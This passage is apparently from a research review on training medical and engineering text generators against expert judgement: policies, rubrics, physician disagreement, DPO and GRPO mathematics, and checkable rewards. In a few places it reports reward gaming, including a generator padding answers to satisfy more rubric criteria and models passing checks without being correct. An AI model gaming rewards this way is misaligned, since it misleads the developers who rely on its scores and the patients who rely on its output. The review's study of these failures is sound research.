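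Policies are narrower, covering one field or organisation. A hospital's policy might require letters to insurers to include only findings that are in the record or that the doctor confirms. A rubric can be narrower still, applying to a single answer. For the MRI letter, one criterion might subtract eight points for reporting leg weakness, while another adds five for describing how the pain limits the patient. Narrower forms are easier to check but contain more decisions by whoever wrote them.

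Developers usually turn a policy into example answers or preference pairs before they train on it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains from the policy itself. A strong language model is given the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The method then uses two copies of the model to be aligned, only one of which has the policy in its prompt. The copy without the policy answers each request, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the other copy. It thus learns to behave as if the policy were in its prompt. To save effort, the method trains on the requests where the policy changes the model's behaviour most.

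The team based its policies on the American Medical Association's Principles, the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals. It lightly rewrote each as instructions to a model. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the answers to unsafe requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

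| Domain | Test | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | MedSafetyBench | 1.753 | 1.100 |
| Law | GuardSet-X | 3.942 | 2.083 |
| Finance | GuardSet-X | 4.294 | 2.212 |
| Finance | TRIDENT | 1.926 | 1.132 |

The model kept most of its knowledge. Its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, whereas supervised fine-tuning on safe example answers reduced it to 46.0%. In finance, the model still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, compared with 85.6% after supervised fine-tuning.

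These results suggest that a written code can change a model's behaviour without experts writing every example. But the tests mainly measure whether a model withholds help with something harmful, and one false sentence in a routine letter may be harder to catch. The medical test's definition of safety also comes from the same Principles as the training policy. Averages above 2 in law and finance mean some answers were still harmful. Wu, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that real policies can be long, ambiguous or overlapping and may need interpretation first, so the objections about vagueness and conflict still apply. They did not test an engineering code.

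*A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (Jin, Ying and colleagues, 2026) bases its alignment target on the norms of one country. The team extracted 1,278 rules from 260 Chinese laws, standards and ethical guidelines. The rules cover 12 high-risk scenarios, such as organ transplantation. Six experts in medicine and bioethics labelled model answers, and the team trained an evaluator model on the labels. The evaluator selected good answers from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them over five rounds.

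Before this training, 16.2% of the small model's answers contained a factual error, broke a law or ethical rule, or gave unsafe advice. Afterwards 3.2% did, about the same as the large model's 3.4%. The training answers had to pass the same six yes-or-no checks used in the test, including whether an answer cites norms and shows empathy. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to pass those checks. Organ transplantation and assisted reproduction remained difficult for all the models. Jin and colleagues suggest that other countries could replace the Chinese documents with their own, but they tested only the Chinese version.

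### Physicians as authors of the target

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria describing what a good answer should contain or avoid. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for misleading or inaccurate content. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians review example answers, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures, and their feedback becomes rubrics. The physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026.

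OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, though not by a very large margin.

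Another measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. In a sample of 3,000 graded examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that physicians scored 0.681 against one another and the grading model GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians. The model can therefore stand in for a physician as a grader about as well as another physician could, although agreement between graders does not show that their grades are correct.

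Borgohain and Mariathas found little support for the idea that physicians disagree mostly because some are stricter than others or because medicine is uncertain. A physician's general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, physicians split in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They split more often, in 28.0% of cases, when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied.

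Better-specified cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all the cases had just two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a real difference of opinion from an inconsistent or careless mark.

OpenAI followed HealthBench with *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a test built on clinicians' own work. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. The researchers selected the 525 tasks partly because OpenAI's models performed poorly on them. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) lists reference scores of 43.7% for answers that physicians wrote and 59.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

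Physicians also scored low on the Chinese test in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 30 criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians found that the answers met 10.2 criteria on average. Some of the answers may have been poor, and most of the physicians in the project's answering and scoring pool were still residents. But rubric writers can also list everything they would like to see, which is more than a busy doctor would write or a reader would need. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean an answer is unsafe.

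The choice of grader and criteria also affects the scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7% when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. They also note the possible conflict of interest when a company publishes a test that evaluates a model it sells. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

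### What disagreement among experts implies

Some questions have no single aligned answer. Suppose an 85-year-old woman with cancer could have a treatment that might give her a few more months but would keep her in hospital for many weeks. Two doctors can agree on every fact and still recommend different things, because they weigh time and comfort differently. If a developer trains a model on the majority's recommendation, every such patient gets the choice that most doctors would make for her. The generated plan should instead set out both options and include a question about what matters to her. Even a unanimous panel of doctors could not settle what matters to her, and lay people may weigh the options differently from doctors. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians' choices between answers matched one another's more often than they matched the original users'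 choices.

Other questions have a correct answer that does not depend on how many people prefer it. A panel of doctors might prefer the letter that reports leg weakness even though the patient's leg is strong, and engineers might approve a report that overstates the strength of a corroded balcony. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. A model trained on doctors' preferences before the trial would have learned to recommend them.

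Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too much on opinion as ground truth and too little on what happened to patients after treatment. They think clinical guidelines do not fully solve this because guidelines are fairly coarse summaries that often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They therefore want outcome data in both training and testing. Outcome data have their own problems, since doctors tend to give different treatments to sicker patients, but the data can reveal an error that all the experts share.

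Many professional judgements mix facts and values. In a hazard analysis, engineers can test how often drivers brake in time for a pedestrian, but they cannot test how much risk the public should have to accept. If a rubric combines the two kinds of judgement in one score, a developer cannot tell whether a low score reflects a mistake or a different view of acceptable risk. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full spread of expert judgements instead of reducing it to one label, so that a test can distinguish an error from agreement with a minority of the experts. The developer can then look for evidence on disputed facts and consult the people who bear the risk about disputed values.

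## Training clinical generators on expert judgement

To train a generator on a doctor's judgement, developers first have to turn that judgement into a number. Clinical projects all use much the same mathematics for this, but they differ in who judges the texts and which parts of a text the number covers, and these choices explain much of their results.

### From a doctor's choice to a score

Suppose a doctor reads a patient's record, $x$, and prefers one treatment plan, $y_w$ (the winner), to another, $y_l$ (the loser). The formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the chance of this choice:

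$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to plan $y$ for record $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

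$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred plan one point above the other, and 1.31 if one point below.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. When both plans are dangerous, the doctor's choice still ranks one above the other, and the data don't record that the preferred plan is unsafe.

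Experts often cannot pick the better of two answers. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains a model to answer medical questions. Its experts saw no clear difference in correctness in up to half of the pairs they compared. Developers usually discard such ties, but Xu and colleagues add a second loss intended to bring the scores of tied answers together, and report that this made the reward model 1% to 2% more accurate. (The printed formula would push the scores apart, so it is probably missing a minus sign.) The reward model judged answers about the causes of disease fairly well, scoring 0.74, but scored only 0.62 on treatment plans and 0.57 on precautions, the questions that call for the most clinical judgement.

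### Raising the score without drifting too far

A generator assigns a probability, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, to every possible text $y$ given the record $x$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. Reinforcement learning looks for parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

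The first term is the average score of the generator's texts. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those texts. It is zero when the generator has not changed and grows as the generator moves away from its starting point. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

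This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can write only two plans for a patient. Before training, it has a 20% chance of writing plan A, which scores 1, and an 80% chance of writing plan B, which scores 0. The best trained model writes plan A 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.3$.

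The penalty preserves both what the model learned earlier and what it failed to learn. At $\beta = 0.3$, a score one point higher multiplies the odds of a plan by about 28. If the starting model would write the right plan once in a million attempts, the trained model would still almost never write it.

DPO uses the same solution but avoids training a reward model. Solving the equation for the score gives

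$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

When this expression replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, $Z(x)$ cancels, because both plans belong to the same patient. What remains contains only probabilities that the two copies of the model can compute:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

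The average now runs over the recorded pairs. Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training with $\beta = 0.3$ doubles the probability of the preferred plan and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.51. It falls by the same amount if the preferred plan becomes half as likely and the rejected plan an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the preferred plan less likely, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody has compared.

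### Scoring plans against one another

In GRPO the generator writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, to the same request $q$, and each answer $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

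Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $t$ indexes them. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability that the generator now gives to token $t$ with the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so that one batch of answers cannot change the generator too much. In their infertility study, Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.001, a value that penalises drift only lightly.

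Their reward for a treatment plan is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.2\, r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dose}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{strategy}}$$

The infertility type, the stimulation protocol and the treatment strategy each earn 1 if they match the charted plan and 0 otherwise. The dose earns 1 if it is within 25 international units (IU) of the charted dose, 0.5 if it is within 50 IU, and 0 otherwise. After weighting, a plan that has the wrong protocol and a dose 40 IU off but is otherwise correct scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The five plans below are invented, but their scores use the real weights.

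| Errors in the plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong protocol, dose 40 IU off | 0.6 | −0.56 |
| None | 1.0 | +1.68 |
| Wrong protocol, dose 60 IU off | 0.5 | −1.12 |
| Wrong strategy, dose 40 IU off | 0.6 | −0.56 |
| Dose 60 IU off | 0.8 | +0.56 |

The average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the first plan's advantage is −0.1/0.18, or about −0.56. (Some software computes the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which gives −0.50.)

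The last plan has a positive advantage even though its dose is badly wrong, so training makes that plan more likely. The comparison can also exaggerate a small fault. If four plans in a group are perfect and the fifth's only fault is a dose 40 IU off, the fifth scores 0.9 and its advantage is −2.0. Training then discourages it more strongly than a plan that also has the wrong protocol, whose advantage is −0.56. An advantage compares a plan with the others in its group and does not measure how much harm the plan could do.

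The initial diagnosis and the written reasoning add nothing to the reward, but the advantage applies to every token of the answer. If the perfect plan in the table rests on an absurd argument, training makes that argument more likely too. Training also makes the group's most careful reasoning less likely if it appears with the first plan, because that plan's protocol was wrong.

### What the infertility study found

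Liu and colleagues used 8,201 records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3. Doctors did not have time to write out their reasoning for thousands of cases, so GPT-4o wrote it, following six sample cases that two specialists had prepared. SFT taught the model to reproduce this reasoning and the charted plan. DPO and GRPO then continued from the SFT model with 1,678 training examples, weighted towards rare and easily confused cases. The fourth method, plain prompting, left the SFT model unchanged and added guidelines to the request, with an instruction to use them only when unsure.

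The team tested all four on 821 cases that it had kept out of training.

| Result on the test cases | SFT | Prompting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy correct | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation protocol correct | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average dose error | 43.9 IU | 48.4 IU | 45.1 IU | 44.9 IU |
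| At least one charted diagnosis found | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| All charted diagnoses found | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy on the first three rows, but it led SFT by less than half a percentage point. Its gain in treatment strategy was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons (adjusted *P* = .118). SFT did slightly better on the protocol and the dose, although GRPO's reward covered both. GRPO's largest gain was in finding all the diagnoses, which the reward did not cover, so it is hard to attribute much of GRPO's improvement to the reward.

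None of the methods chose protocols well. Every method scored below 9 out of 100 on macro-F1, which here gives all twelve protocols equal weight. A model that named the most common protocol for every patient would be right 63% of the time and score about 6.

GRPO also changed how well the model performed for different groups of patients. ICSI, a common procedure in which the laboratory injects a single sperm into each egg, is often used when the man's sperm is the problem. The F1 score for standard ICSI fell from 60.1 with SFT to 54.2 with GRPO, while the score for ordinary in vitro fertilisation rose from 83.1 to 85.9. Liu and colleagues suggest, but cannot confirm from their data, that sperm results were harder to use because they appeared only in free text, whereas most of the structured data described the woman.

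The model got worse with more DPO training. After one pass through the preference data, it chose the right strategy in 75.0% of cases. This fell to 12% after two passes and to 9.4% after a run of up to ten, about the same as guessing at random among eleven strategies. Accuracy on the infertility type fell from 92.2% to 72% and then 53.6%. Liu and colleagues reported the one-pass model as their DPO result, but even that model had lost more than half its ability to name a correct diagnosis. The DPO loss allows such a collapse because it does not require the preferred text to stay likely, but the study did not test whether this was the cause.

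Two reproductive specialists who co-authored the study then reviewed the SFT and GRPO plans for 100 patients without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale, SFT averaged 4.17 for reasoning and GRPO 4.08. For treatment feasibility, SFT averaged 4.21 and GRPO 4.09. Neither difference was significant after correction (*P* = .07 and .06).

The two reviewers also chose the best of three answers, one from SFT, one from GRPO and one charted by the patient's own doctor. They chose SFT in 51.2% of cases, GRPO in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. In direct comparisons, SFT beat GRPO 66.2% of the time, a statistically significant result. But one reviewer preferred SFT in 77.5% of these comparisons and the other in only 54%, so much of the overall preference came from one reviewer. The two gave identical scores only 41% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.05, where 0 means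 chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can mislead when nearly all scores are 4 or 5, as they were here, but two measures that allow for this were still only 0.26 and 0.32.

The low share for the charted plan does not show that the models planned better than doctors. Doctors made the charted decisions, but GPT-4o drafted the accompanying reasoning and specialists edited it. Liu and colleagues warn that the reviewers may have liked the models' fuller answers because of how they were presented.

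The reviewers found hallucinations in 18.5% of SFT outputs and 15% of GRPO outputs. Most were harmless additions, such as an invented breast cyst. Reviewers flagged outputs 67 times, and 10 of those flags were for content that could have caused real harm if a clinician had acted on it. Liu and colleagues consider neither model ready for clinical use.

Their main finding, which they call an "alignment paradox", is that training can raise a model's measured accuracy while doctors come to trust its plans less. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because both the gain in accuracy and the loss in ratings were small and uncertain, and they describe the clinical findings as exploratory. In a more informative analysis, plans with exactly the charted dose received almost the same feasibility ratings as plans with a different dose (4.23 against 4.19 for SFT, and 4.07 against 4.10 for GRPO). Matching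 the chart was therefore nearly unrelated to convincing a specialist in this sample. Perhaps several doses were reasonable for many patients, or perhaps the reviewers did not check the dose closely. A developer who trains a model to match charts cannot assume that specialists will rate its plans higher, and training on specialists' ratings may not bring the plans closer to the charts.

### Where a rejected answer helps

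Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) got much better results from DPO in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They trained two small, now old models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with DPO. Each cell gives the result before training, after SFT and after DPO.

| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
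| Answer medical exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choose who answers a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The abstract and the results section give different values for Mistral's SFT score on the fourth task.)

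The infection task has an explicit rule that the patient must have both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The models learned it with SFT alone, and DPO added nothing. DPO helped both models with the exam questions, the summaries and the choice of who should answer a message, but on urgency it helped only Llama 3. DPO used two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

Savage and colleagues think that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while examples of bad answers teach a model to recognise subtler patterns. They measured only the results, so this explanation is a conjecture. Their pairs differ from most preference data. For the exam questions, the preferred answer came from the answer key and the rejected one was a wrong option chosen at random, so DPO rewarded correctness rather than taste. At least two physicians graded each open-ended answer and agreed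 97.2% of the time, which makes the exam result the strongest. One physician, also an author, decided the right answer for each message. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred versions and a weaker model, Llama 2 7B, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the trained models' summaries, so the higher ratings may show only that the models had learned to write more like GPT-4.

Most of Savage and colleagues' tasks also have short answers, and the team stopped training when the error on separate validation cases levelled off. Liu and colleagues applied DPO to complete plans with long reasoning. Either difference could explain why one team saw steady gains and the other a collapse, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

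DPO also suits errors that can be removed from a text without changing the rest. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so models trained on their reports write phrases such as "unchanged since the previous exam" even when given only one image. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), Oishi Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove references to earlier exams from real reports, then used DPO to train models to prefer the edited reports to the originals. The number of lines mentioning invented earlier exams fell by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while automatic measures of clinical accuracy held steady. Because the training targeted one kind of false statement, there is little reason to expect it to reduce missed fractures.

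### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can supply the reasons that a preference mark leaves out, and several teams now use rubrics to compute the reward in GRPO.

Lyu and colleagues first tried SFT on 3,000 questions from HealthBench, using answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy the physicians' rubrics. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but the model showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other questions. It had apparently memorised the requirements of particular rubrics.

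They then built a training set of 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers. Three physicians judged which answer was better, and the majority decided. GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria that would explain the choice, one physician suggested changes, and a second had to agree to the result. The team reports that 111 physicians took part and that the work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and two dollars per question. This is cheap for expert supervision, but it left the physicians little time to think about each criterion.

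During training, the language model Qwen3-32B checked each answer against its rubric. On a sample of HealthBench answers, its verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader, 87.6% of the time. The generator was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

| Rubrics in training | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
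| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principles, more questions | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

HealthBench Hard contains HealthBench's more difficult questions, and the other two columns come from a separate medical test. The unrevised drafts produced about nine tenths of the revised rubrics' gain on HealthBench Hard. The revisions improved reasoning but came with a lower safety score. Even the unrevised drafts relied on the physicians' judgement, because GPT-5.1 wrote them knowing which answer the physicians had preferred. The results suggest that the physicians' quick choices contributed more than their slower edits.

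The "principles" in the table are 119 general rules that the team derived from the rubrics with physicians' help. For example, when only a physical examination could settle a question, the answer should state this and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into a rubric for each new question, which let the team add 16,872 questions without asking physicians to write anything more.

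These gains partly reflect an improvement in the model's general style of answering. After training on the physicians' rubrics, its score on a creative-writing test rose from 13.2 to 55.3, which medical knowledge does not explain. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the method mainly improves helpfulness and safety rather than depth of reasoning. The main test, HealthBench, also uses rubrics, so it rewards much the same behaviour as the training.

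An ordinary rubric lets a model make up for a dangerous statement by meeting enough other criteria. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, try to prevent this with a reward of the form

$$R = \min(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 1 + m) - \lambda S_3$$

$S_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the essential content the answer contains. $S_2$ counts extras, such as reassuring a worried patient, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The weight $\alpha$ is below 1, $m$ lets extras raise the score above 1, and $\lambda$ is at least $1 + m$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $m = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, a complete answer with two extras scores 1.2. If the same answer also contains one safety violation, it scores 0, the same as a harmless answer that meets none of the criteria.

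Geng and colleagues call safety a veto, but within GRPO it protects less than a veto would. If every answer in a group contains one violation, the most complete answer still has a positive advantage, and training makes that answer more likely. The veto also depends on detecting violations, and the team's best reward model detected 86.8% of them on the team's own test.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote these rubrics, and medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500. Each corrected batch served as examples for the next. GPT-4.1 judged the training answers and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. Licensed physicians checked every answer to the 795 test questions against its rubric, with a weighted kappa of 0.88. Agreement was far higher than in the infertility study, probably because a narrow criterion is easier to judge than the overall feasibility of a plan.

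Geng and colleagues used their reward model to train the generator Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The trained generator scored 53.6 on HealthBench and 76.4 on their own test, while rival training methods reached at most 47.4 and 71.8. In their abstract, they claim larger gains from training, of 22.3% in the generator's accuracy and 21.7% in its safety. Those figures match a different comparison in the paper, between the reward model and the untrained Qwen3-8B as judges of other models' answers. For example, the reward model's overall judging accuracy was 86.55%, compared with 64.30% for the untrained model.

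### Checking single statements

Preferences and rubrics do not cover every sentence, so an answer can meet all of a rubric's criteria and still contain a false statement. Xu and colleagues therefore include a reward based on checking individual statements. One model splits an answer into statements that each express one medical fact. Software then searches medical databases for relevant passages, and another model judges whether each statement agrees with them. For example, an answer about a drug might contain twelve statements, of which eleven pass and one, about its use in pregnancy, fails.

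This method comes much closer to rewarding correctness than the others do, but it is only as good as the judge. On a test of 3,500 samples, the judge recognised 91.6% of the correct assertions but only 34.6% of the incorrect ones, so roughly two in three false statements passed as true. When the judge labelled a statement false, it was right 55.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues respond by giving a reward more weight when the model scores poorly on it. The extra weight cannot recover errors that the judge missed, and a generator can learn to make errors of that kind.

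The assertion check is one of many rewards in their system, which also uses rubrics. Three strong language models supply most of the reference answers behind these rubrics, and the software searches for outside evidence when the models disagree. The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers that people had ranked. The rubrics ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time when the worse answer had badly misread the question, 56% when it posed a medical risk, and only 33% when it contradicted itself. Early in training, the generator learned to write long, repetitive answers that matched more criteria, so the team added a penalty for padding.

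Xu and colleagues also tested the system with users. The share of answers that met the company's measure of completion, which the company treats as a sign that users will return, rose from 64.0% to 70.2%. The team also trained another reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate offline comparison, the other rewards raised the model's honesty score from 0.770 to 0.830, but adding the reward based on user ratings lowered it to 0.779.

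## Training engineering generators on calculations, simulations and standards

Developers of engineering generators can sometimes reward correct results directly, without collecting experts' opinions, because a program can compute results such as the forces in a beam. Whether a doctor should trust a treatment plan is not something a program can compute. Direct rewards work only for the parts of a document that a program can read, and training then rewards only what the program checks.

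### From a readable design to a training signal

Song attributes AI's recent progress in mathematics, programming and chip design to reinforcement learning, which is effective in these fields because a program can check the work in under a second and always gives the same verdict on the same input. The program can do this because people in these fields write their work in a form that software can parse, such as source code.

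Grading must be fast because reinforcement learning requires so many answers to be graded. A modest run that samples 16 answers to each of 1,200 requests produces 19,200 answers. A program that takes 200 milliseconds per answer can grade them all in about an hour, while an engineer who spends an hour on each would need more than nine working years.

Song's prototype checks designs that people write as structured text. It first checks that the file is well formed and has all its required fields, then that every part mentioned exists and that the connectors fit. Further rules check, for example, that the supply can deliver the power the equipment draws, or that an aisle meets the minimum width. This fast checker does not include exact geometry, physical simulation or an engineer's approval.

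To test the prototype, Song planted 15 errors in the design of a telecom rack, such as an overloaded power outlet and two servers in the same slot. The prototype found all 15 with no false alarms. Its rules covered these kinds of error, so the test gives no evidence about errors that no rule covers. Song has not yet trained a model on this feedback, so the claim that such training would improve models for this kind of physical design is still a prediction based on results in other fields.

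Most prose is not in a form that software can check. A hazard analysis might state that a driver at 10 km/h can usually stop before reaching a pedestrian. Software can compute that the car travels 2.8 metres during a one-second reaction time, but only after someone has turned the sentence into a speed, a distance and a reaction time. Even if the analysis has a field for the reaction time that a program can read, someone still has to decide whether one second is reasonable for a driver whose car has just accelerated by itself.

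### The right answer for the wrong beam

Suppose a beam spans six metres between two simple supports and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons on every metre. The total load is 60 kilonewtons, so each support pushes up with 30. At the middle of the beam, this push produces a moment of 30 × 3 = 90 kilonewton-metres. The load on that half of the beam, 30 kilonewtons acting on average 1.5 metres away, takes off 45. The largest moment is therefore 45 kilonewton-metres, as the standard formula also gives, with $w$ for the load per metre and $L$ for the span:

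$$M_{\max} = \frac{wL^2}{8} = \frac{10 \times 6^2}{8} = 45\ \text{kNm}$$

This value matches a solver's result, and a developer could use the match as a reward. But suppose the client's brief gives a floor load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre and places the beams three metres apart. Each beam then carries a strip of floor three metres wide, or 15 kilonewtons per metre, and the largest moment is 67.5 kilonewton-metres. A draft that mistakenly used a spacing of two metres would give a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. Its arithmetic would still match the solver's, but the beam would be designed for only two thirds of the moment it has to bear.

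The draft set up the wrong problem and then solved it correctly. A checker that recalculates the moment from the draft's own load and span can catch only errors in the solution. A checker that compares the result with 67.5 can also catch errors in the setup, but someone must first work out the correct load. This is easy in training, where developers generate problems from templates and know every value in advance. In an engineering office, the engineer asks for a draft because nobody has worked out the answer yet.

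*PEARL* (2026) uses known answers in this way to train a model to turn plain-language descriptions into optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, which a solver then solves. The main reward depends on whether the solver's result matches the expected value. This tests the formulation only partly, because a model could leave out a limit that doesn't affect the best plan in one example, earn the full reward, and make the same omission where the limit matters.

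The expected answer can also be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes training tasks in which the reference solution and the checker derived the answer the same way. If both contained the same mistake, the checker accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. Such shared mistakes were the main reason tasks falsely appeared too hard to solve in any of four attempts. The developers now trust a difficult task only after an independent check substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. For the beam, an independent check would have to start from the floor plan, because one that started from 10 kilonewtons per metre would repeat the error.

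A model can also misstate a problem by misreading its diagram. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), ChatGPT-5 solved 17 of 25 statics problems presented as diagrams. It answered all the conceptual questions correctly but only 40% of those that needed several steps or a practical application. Accuracy was higher when the problems were given as text, which suggests that misreading the diagrams caused some of the errors. The problem set is small, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

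*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes six beams that are physically impossible as described. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected all six. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected one, accepted three and gave no answer to the other two. Even a perfect score on six beams is compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 61%.

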